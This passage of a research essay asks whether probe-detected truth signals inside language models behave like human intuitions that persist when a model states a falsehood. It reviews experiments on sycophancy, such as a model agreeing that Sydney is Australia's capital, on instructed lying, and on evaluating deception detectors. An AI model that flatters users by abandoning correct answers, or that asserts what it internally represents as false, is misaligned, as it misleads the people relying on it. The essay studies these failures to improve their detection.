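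Two-way probes could therefore produce false dissociations. Suppose a user credits an invention to the wrong obscure engineer, and the model agrees. A two-way probe must classify the claim as true or false, and if it outputs "false", the model seems to have contradicted itself. But the model may have no information about the engineer, in which case nothing inside it contradicts its answer. A three-way probe could help researchers exclude such cases.

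The "neither" signal might still be a response to unfamiliar names. Unfamiliar names and the lack of a verdict usually occur together, but no model could know whether "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" is true, although every word in it is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation.

They also found that the directions for true and false were far from exact opposites. The third category may explain part of this, because each probe also has to exclude the "neither" statements. Both directions may therefore point away from those statements, which would make the directions less opposed even if true and false lay on a single line.

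Finally, they pushed hidden states along each probe's direction just before the word that makes a statement true, such as "Latvia" after "The city of Riga is in". They measured how much more the push affected the correct word than a random one, relative to the remaining variation. The effect was 0.44 for the new probe, 0.41 for the one from Bürger and colleagues and 0.16 for a simple difference of averages. The Bürger probe had nearly the same effect as the new one although it classified statements much less well, so how well a direction classifies statements is a poor guide to how much it influences the output.

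### How easily a model stops accepting a truth

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the new probe to study stability in sixteen open-weight models. Their framework, P-StaT, changes which of the neither statements count as true, then counts retractions, which are true statements no longer classed as true. Some of the neither statements were invented, like the one about Staakess, and others came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

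In one version, the researchers relabelled the "neither" statements as true and retrained the probe. In the other, they put 100 of these statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was correct. The table gives retractions as a share of all true statements tested.

| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
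| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical uses | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

The invented statements caused more retractions in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content is what most destabilizes a model's beliefs.

But the two versions measure different things. Retraining a probe leaves the model and its hidden states unchanged, so the model can't have given up a belief. The retractions show that the hidden states for invented definitions lie close to those for true ones, so it is hard to draw a boundary that includes the invented definitions without excluding some true ones. For cities, relabelling random noise as true caused almost as many retractions (1.8%) as relabelling the invented statements.

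The prompts did change the models' answers. For cities, the models initially accepted only about 61% of the true statements, and they stopped accepting roughly 59% of those when the prompt included the invented statements. But the comparison prompt had no added statements, and a hundred ordinary sentences might also have disrupted some answers.

Neither version tests whether the internal truth signal persists when the stated answer changes. Researchers could test this by fixing a probe in advance and applying it while the model reads the added statements.

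### What a conflict means on different accounts of belief

Whether the signal is a belief also depends on what a belief is. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that having beliefs requires both internal representations and dispositions to act. They say a representation should carry information about the world and affect behaviour, among other conditions. They give the example of a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe might have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it. To rule this out, researchers edit the hidden state for a square and check whether the model's next move changes to fit the altered board.

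On this account, the signal in the Sydney case could be a belief that the model doesn't state, but only if changing the signal would change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations but inconclusive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act, so they leave open whether the models have beliefs.

Interpretationists such as Davidson instead attribute whatever beliefs make the best sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, often reason in a similar way. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In more theatrical scenarios, the message "You can stop roleplaying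 now" almost always made it say it was Gemini again. They infer that the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false answer was better described as honest.

An interpretationist would therefore ask the model that agreed about Sydney more questions. If it returned to Canberra as soon as the user stopped insisting, that would be evidence that it had believed all along that Canberra was the right answer. If it defended Sydney in many differently worded conversations, the interpretationist would conclude that it believed Sydney, whatever a probe indicated. Smith and colleagues warn that questioning can fail to reveal what a model believes when the model is keeping up a lie, and that current models' beliefs may not be definite enough to settle every case.

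Other philosophers identify belief with dispositions. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions typical of someone who believes it, including dispositions to act, reason and feel. Someone with only some of them is between believing and not believing. On this view, a model that tells one user Australia's capital is Sydney, tells the next it is Canberra and addresses a letter to parliament correctly has mixed dispositions, and there may be no further fact about which city it takes to be the capital. A probe's reading would matter only as a clue to what the model is disposed to do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, similarly argue that matching internal states to beliefs and desires is too fragile unless behaviour supports the match.

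### What would mark the signal as a seeming

A signal that falls short of belief might still do more than bare information. As the set axiom and the Müller-Lyer lines illustrate, a seeming usually inclines a person towards a judgement, the person can overrule it without being incoherent, and once overruled it no longer guides what they do. These features suggest that a belief, a seeming and bare information would produce different results when a model has given a wrong answer while its internal truth signal favours the correct one.

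| Test | Belief | Seeming | Bare information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing the signal move the answer margin further towards the wrong answer? | yes | yes | no |
| If evidence against the signal changes the answer, does the signal change too? | it should | it need not | it need not |
| Does the signal decide what the model does in related tasks? | usually | no | no |

Pandey's experiment with Gemma-2-2B partly tests for the inclination, but it shows the shared attention heads pushing against agreement only where they succeeded in preventing it. The test in the table requires cases where the model had already given in. It also requires measuring the margin, because the answer in those cases is wrong with or without the signal. Ying and colleagues found that pushes along truth directions had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B when it initially favoured the wrong answer, which is mild evidence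 against a strong inclination. Even a clear effect would distinguish a seeming only from bare information, not from a belief, because beliefs also incline people towards judgements. Some philosophers would not require a seeming to involve this inclination, since Bengson's Professor Smith has an intuition but is no longer inclined to believe it.

The second feature comes from Koksvik's test of rational criticism. The test doesn't carry over directly, because it is unclear whether a language model is open to rational criticism. It also wouldn't distinguish a seeming from bare information, since a broken thermometer isn't irrational either. The table therefore uses Helton's idea that a believer can revise a belief in response to evidence.

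Slocum and colleagues came close to this test when they implanted facts in language models. On standard probes, the signal mostly changed with the answer, as a belief should, but their more demanding probes were inconclusive. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the signal also followed the model's answers, but a change in the model's role may explain this better than a response to evidence.

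To test whether an overruled signal still guides action, researchers need a task beyond the original question. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will cut two boards to the same length even though the lines still look unequal. After a model has agreed that the capital is Sydney, researchers could similarly ask it to arrange a delivery to the national parliament. If it consistently chose Sydney, the signal would have stopped guiding its actions. If it chose Canberra, the signal would be acting like a belief that the model had not stated. Researchers should hide the delivery address from the user, since otherwise the model might choose Sydney only to keep agreeing with the user. The smart-oven test by Slocum and colleagues is the right kind of test because it required the model to act on the claim, but the signal had usually changed too, so there was often no conflict to test.

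Together, the first and third tests require a signal that still affects the margin but no longer decides the outcome. A weak belief could have the same effect. A model that was 20% confident in Canberra would lean slightly towards it and still answer Sydney. Researchers could distinguish a weak belief from a seeming by giving the model increasingly strong evidence for Sydney. Its confidence in Canberra should fall as the evidence gets stronger, whereas a seeming could stay as strong as before. Similarly, measuring the lines again makes a person surer that they are equal but doesn't make them look more equal.

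## The analogy, premise by premise

Someone who thinks a model's internal truth signal resembles a persisting intuition could argue as follows. Let p be a truth the model has just contradicted, for example, that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

1. The internal truth signal has the content that p.
2. In stating otherwise, the model rejects p.
3. The signal persists through the rejection.
4. Left alone, the signal would incline the model to assert p.
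5. So the signal stands to the stated answer as a seeming stands to a contrary belief.

The argument is a reconstruction, and none of the works discussed here presents it. The assessments of its premises are also new, though they are based on published experiments.

Other writers have applied the word "intuition" to language models in different senses. Ron Sun, in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), considers the claim that language models correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct, since both come from extensive repeated experience. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* uses the word for a model's answers to philosophical thought experiments, without expecting these to resemble human answers. In either sense, the intuition in the Sydney case would be the answer "Sydney", whereas the argument above places it in the hidden state that contradicts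 that answer.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses a conflict inside a single system. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief. The first belief is about the world and the second is about the agent's own justification, whereas in the Müller-Lyer case both states are about the lines.

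### What the signal is about

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that philosophers usually set for a state to represent something. First, the state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and that information must guide what the system does. Second, the state must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. Many theories avoid this result by tying what the state represents to what it has the function of detecting, which depends on the evolution or learning that produced it.

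A successful probe shows only that the hidden state carries information. Keeling and Street, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), point out that a probe could predict truth better than chance even if the states it reads were desires rather than degrees of confidence. Probes also face a counterpart of the flies-or-bees problem, because for ordinary facts the true answer is also the one in most reference works and the one a helpful assistant would give. In the opposite-day game, where the true answer and the expected one differ, the first probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained followed the expected answer.

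Millière and Buckner suggest a test for whether a state is about a feature. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe classes the hidden state as plural. Researchers then shift the state towards singular without changing anything else. If the model now produces the singular verb, that is evidence that the state misrepresented the subject and that this caused the error. A similar test for truth would start with a question where both the model's answer and the signal are wrong, then correct the signal and check whether the answer changes to match. Dissociations can't provide this evidence because the signal is already right in those cases, so support for premise 1 has to come from cases where the signal and the answer agree.

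Premise 1 should be that the signal presents p as true, since having the right content isn't enough either. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a person who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while a person who only imagines it has not. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Appearances have a similar standard, since the look of the Müller-Lyer lines is inaccurate in a way that a daydream about them wouldn't be.

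According to Hofweber and colleagues, pretraining alone can't give a model's states this standard, because the states' function is to predict text, and a false picture of the world would serve that function better if it predicted text better. Fine-tuning on human feedback can supply the standard if the raters reward truthful answers. This account is awkward for the comparison with intuition. When Ying and colleagues tested ordinary truth probes on sycophantic answers, the probes did better in the versions of the models without post-training, which on this account are the least likely to have states that aim at truth. Raters may also reward agreement, so the same training could push the states toward agreement as well as truth.

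Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. They argue that language models meet five kinds of condition on representation, including one that requires the states to come from a selection process, which they think training provides. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for simple facts in ordinary prompts, but much less secure for prompts that produce a false answer, where the rival contents no longer coincide.

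### Whether the model rejects anything

Rejecting p means believing that p is false, but a speaker can deny p without believing it is false. Some of the students in Asch's experiments said that unequal lines were equal while believing otherwise. If a model's answer is insincere in this way, its internal truth signal corresponds to the student's belief. The argument then fails at premise 2, even if the signal has the right content and persists.

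The answer may also be neither sincere nor insincere. A recorded announcement that plays at the wrong station gives passengers false information, but nobody has lied or changed their mind. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or make assertions in the relevant sense. It also describes a common strategy for detecting lies by looking for a model's "beliefs" among its internal states and comparing them with its outputs. That strategy treats the signal as the belief. The analogy with intuition requires the stated answer to express the belief, so a single mismatch between signal and answer can't support both interpretations.

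A sincere answer should have effects beyond the sentence that states it. Agolli says that a belief serves as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and guides what the agent does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to measure something close to this. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs about every case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets, and supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all of them. For a yes-or-no decision they used the formula

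logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the constants α and β describe how belief translates into action for a particular question. For example, if α is 0 and β is 2, a degree of belief of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) makes the odds of a "yes" 16 to 1.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

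A similar experiment could test whether a model that has agreed that Sydney is the capital has rejected Canberra. Researchers would ask it for a probability, offer it bets and give it tasks that depend on which city is the capital. If a single z in favour of Sydney predicted all of these responses, the stated answer would express what the model acts on, and premise 2 would be true in at least a functional sense. If the other responses favoured Canberra, only the stated answer would favour Sydney.

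Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers, which didn't detectably improve the predictions. So there was no sign in their tasks of a second state competing with the belief. This is only mild evidence against the analogy, because no user was pressing the models to agree, and a seeming that someone has overruled may have little effect on their decisions.

### What persistence means for a model

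A language model computes its hidden states afresh for each prompt, so a signal can't carry over from one conversation to the next. Persistence has to mean that the signal appears whether or not the prompt contains the misleading remark. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in a similar way. When someone looks away from the lines and back, the visual system processes them again, and they again appear unequal.

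Some hidden states stay unchanged within a single conversation, but they are poor evidence that a signal survives rejection. A hidden state can't depend on later tokens, so the states from before a user's objection stay the same whatever the user writes. They reflect only what the model had processed by then. A test of persistence needs a state that the model computes after the objection, as it works out its new answer.

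The test also needs facts that the model gets right on its own. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophancy only when the model judges the fact correctly, because agreement about an unfamiliar fact may come from ignorance. This is the right filter, and 71,708 pairs of statements passed it. But the assistant's replies in that dataset are scripted. Each format uses one fixed reply, such as "Yes, that's right", whether the user is right or wrong, so a probe can't detect falsehood from the reply alone. The model is also reading an agreement it didn't generate, so a signal of error there wouldn't be one that the model had rejected.

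In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, the model did change its own answer. Even when they filtered their sycophancy examples by correctness, ordinary truth probes failed to transfer to those examples, so the model's ignorance probably doesn't explain the failure. This counts against premise 3, although a difference in format may still be partly responsible.

Transplants from a prompt without the user's opinion can't show persistence, because they supply states that the model may no longer have had once the user gave that opinion. This limit applies even though Chen and colleagues used such transplants to replace the outputs of 20 opinion heads in Gemma-2-9B and cut sycophantic answers to 13.1% of the selected cases. Koksvik, for another purpose, gives the example of a white wall that looks blue through blue lenses. The wall would look white again if the viewer took the glasses off, but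 no white appearance persists while they are on. The model is in a similar position if a user's opinion prevents the correct answer from forming.

It is also unclear whose signal persists. The person who measures the lines is the same person who still sees them as unequal. Smolin and Wilder note that a model's beliefs might belong to the base model, to an instance of it in a particular conversation, or to a persona it has taken on. If seemings belong to instances, comparing two prompts is like comparing Asch's students with those who wrote their answers alone. The comparison shows how the question seems to a similar subject who hasn't heard the false opinion. To observe persistence in one instance, we would need to read its signal before and after the user's remark. The choice matters in practice because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned.

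### Whether the signal inclines the model to answer correctly

If a model gives the right answer until a user objects, something inclines it towards that answer. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the internal truth signal inclines it towards that answer.

Ying and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer less often when its original answer was correct and when it was more confident. Agolli cites a similar result from Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who found that Gemma 3 12B was very sensitive to contrary advice below a certain level of confidence and abruptly became resistant above it. An inclination should behave this way, since a stronger one takes more to overcome.

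But these experiments measure confidence by the model's output probabilities, which differ from a probe's reading. The more direct evidence is mixed. Pandey found attention heads that help Gemma-2-2B resist a user's false opinion, but Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along truth directions changed its preferences very little.

The results on confidence also suggest a difference from the philosophers' examples. The set axiom still seems strongly true to Bealer after he has rejected it. But if models mostly give in to users when they weren't confident to begin with, the signals that users override were mostly weak.

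### A second belief

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because the signal could be a second belief that contradicts the first. Koksvik rules this out for people by arguing that someone with a false intuition isn't open to the criticism that contradictory beliefs deserve. He tentatively suggests that this is because epistemic states form a hierarchy with belief at the top, so a belief normally overrules a conflicting appearance and leaves no serious conflict. Two contradictory beliefs are on the same level, so neither overrules the other.

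This reasoning applies only to systems subject to norms of rationality. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an irrational person, who violates such norms, from an arational toaster, which isn't subject to them. They argue that the norms requiring consistent beliefs apply to some language models and not to others. If a model isn't subject to those norms, Koksvik's test can't distinguish a seeming from a contradictory belief, so only functional differences could.

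### Zeno and the reversed polarity

The model's internal signal is right and its stated answer is wrong, whereas in the illusion the seeming is false and the belief is true. This difference doesn't defeat the analogy by itself, because a true seeming can also persist in someone who believes the opposite.

The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, for example, argued that motion is impossible. To cross a room, a person must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Zeno concluded that nobody can cross the room, because nobody can complete an endless series of tasks.

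A student might find no mistake in this argument and sincerely conclude that motion is impossible. Motion could easily still seem possible to her whenever she thought about it, just as the set axiom still seems true to Bealer. She might later learn that the distances 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to exactly 1, and that at a steady speed the times also add up to a finite total, so the endless series of steps doesn't take forever. She would then believe again that motion is possible. Until then, her seeming would be true and her belief false, as in the model cases, and the seeming would still persist.

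The reversal does change what persistence is evidence of. Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler provides excellent evidence that they are equal, yet they still look unequal, which is a good reason to deny that the appearance is a belief. A user who insists that the answer is Sydney provides pressure but very little evidence, and a well-founded belief ought to survive that. So if a model's signal survives a user's insistence, that is no reason to deny that the signal is a belief.

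Evidence and pressure overlap. Testimony is a kind of evidence, especially from someone who claims to be an expert, and Asch's students who yielded in judgement took the majority's answers as a reason to doubt their eyes. But the contrast suggests a better experiment. Researchers could give a model a plausible but faulty proof that p is false, with no user whose approval is at stake, and then check whether the model relies on the conclusion in unrelated tasks. If it did, and a probe with a threshold fixed in advance still classified p as true, the model would be in much the same position as Zeno's student.

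Research methods may also be partly responsible for the reversal. Researchers train truth probes to reproduce correct labels. Suppose a model had learned that a myth is false, but its hidden states still presented the myth as true. A probe that detected this would output "true" for a false statement, and the researchers would probably count that as the probe's error. Language models could therefore have a close counterpart of the Müller-Lyer illusion without anyone noticing.

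### Six cases

The table applies the premises to six situations in which a model's answer and its internal signal can disagree. The experiments behind it used open-weight models, most with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

| Case | Does the signal have the content that p? | Does the model reject p? | Does the signal persist? | Would it incline the model to assert p? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
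| A verifier that always says YES | partly | no | no misleading prompt to compare | no | a misplaced threshold |
| A question that invites a misconception | plausibly | possibly | untested | slightly | a possible conflict without persistence |
| A user states a wrong opinion | yes for "the user is wrong", on average | unknown | not shown | in some models | fails for the correct answer, open for "the user is wrong" |
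| "Are you sure?" | unclear | possibly | possibly | probably | the closest candidate |
| An instructed lie | yes | no | yes | yes | resembles a liar's belief |
| Role-play | doubtful | unclear | mostly no | unclear | fails |

The small model that output YES for every conclusion hadn't rejected anything. Its main fault was a misplaced threshold, and it output YES without being pressured to.

Some models do better at judging their own answers but still do worse than a probe. Agolli cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which a model's own assessment of whether its answers were true had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the probe. A misplaced threshold can't explain that gap, but the gap doesn't show that the model ever reached the correct verdict and rejected it.

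When a model repeats a popular misconception, there is no user to please, so there is more reason than usual to think its answer is sincere. But an intuition can survive rejection only if the claim seemed true beforehand, and the model may never have favoured the truth. Researchers can't check by deleting the myth from the prompt, because it comes from the training data. The model may be more like a person who believes a myth and has also read some evidence against it.

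When a user names a wrong answer, whether a signal of truth persists depends on whether we mean the correct answer or the fact that the user is wrong. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, information about the correct option didn't reach the last token once the user had named another, so there was no signal of it to persist at that position. The model may still represent the fact that the user is wrong, but Pandey's averages don't show that it does when it gives in. It is also unknown whether the agreement is sincere.

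The "Are you sure?" case is more promising because the model has just given the right answer, and some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B still encode that answer after the user objects. Agolli holds that when a model backs down under such pushback, it has given up its belief. If so, the model may now believe the opposite, as premise 2 requires. But the heads may encode only what the model said earlier, and someone can remember answering "Canberra" without still finding it true.

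The model instructed to lie satisfies every premise except the one about rejection. Probes could still read the truth from its earlier layers while it lied, but it gave false answers because the prompt asked for them, not because it had rejected the truth. If the signal corresponds to any human state here, it is the belief a person holds while lying about it.

In the role-play about chakras, the signal changed along with the answer, so it did not persist. On opposite day, a retrained probe did still detect the truth, but saying the opposite of a claim in a game doesn't mean rejecting the claim. If beliefs belong to personas, the chakra enthusiast may believe what it says, and then there is no conflict. If they belong to the base model, the knowledge may remain in its parameters without appearing in the states that the probe reads.

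Across the six cases, the signal persists most clearly where the answer is least sincere. This may be because a model has to work out the truth to lie consistently. Retraining on false documents, by contrast, changed what a model acted on and mostly changed the readings of standard truth probes too. If this pattern is general, a model will seldom reject a truth while keeping a signal in its favour.

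### Feeling and justification

Some philosophers would reject the comparison because they think a seeming has to be felt. Koksvik concludes that intuitions are experiences, and on that view a model without consciousness has no seemings. The argument partly avoids this objection because it concludes only that the signal and the answer are related in the way that a seeming and a belief are. Philosophers who take intuitions to be inclinations to believe may not require a special feeling either. A weaker objection is harder to avoid. People can usually report how things seem to them, which is how we know that the set axiom still seems true to Bealer. Agolli distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it can use when making judgements about itself, and cites experiments by Lindsey (2025) that planted known concepts in models' internal states. Even under the best conditions,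 the most capable models could report these concepts only about 20% of the time. A signal that the model can't report lacks a usual feature of seemings, whether or not seemings must be felt.

If the analogy did hold, the signal might justify a belief. Huemer, in *Evidence Is Seemings*, holds that all justification for belief comes from seemings. On that view, a model whose signal favoured Canberra would have some reason to believe it, and a user's bare insistence on Sydney would do little to defeat that reason. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* explains that the theory fits with a view on which justification depends entirely on the believer's own mental states, so the reason would belong to the model. A researcher reading a probe needs to know how reliable it is, like someone reading a thermometer. The model might need to know this too if it learned to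 monitor its own signal, since McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, discuss their earlier argument that an appearance loses its inherent power to justify once its subject becomes aware of it on reflection. A good overall record wouldn't be enough. In an example Agolli invented, an agent's assessment of its own reasoning is right in 920 of 1,000 cases but wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps. Similarly, a probe's accuracy on ordinary statements is a poor guide to how often it is right when it contradicts the model's answer.
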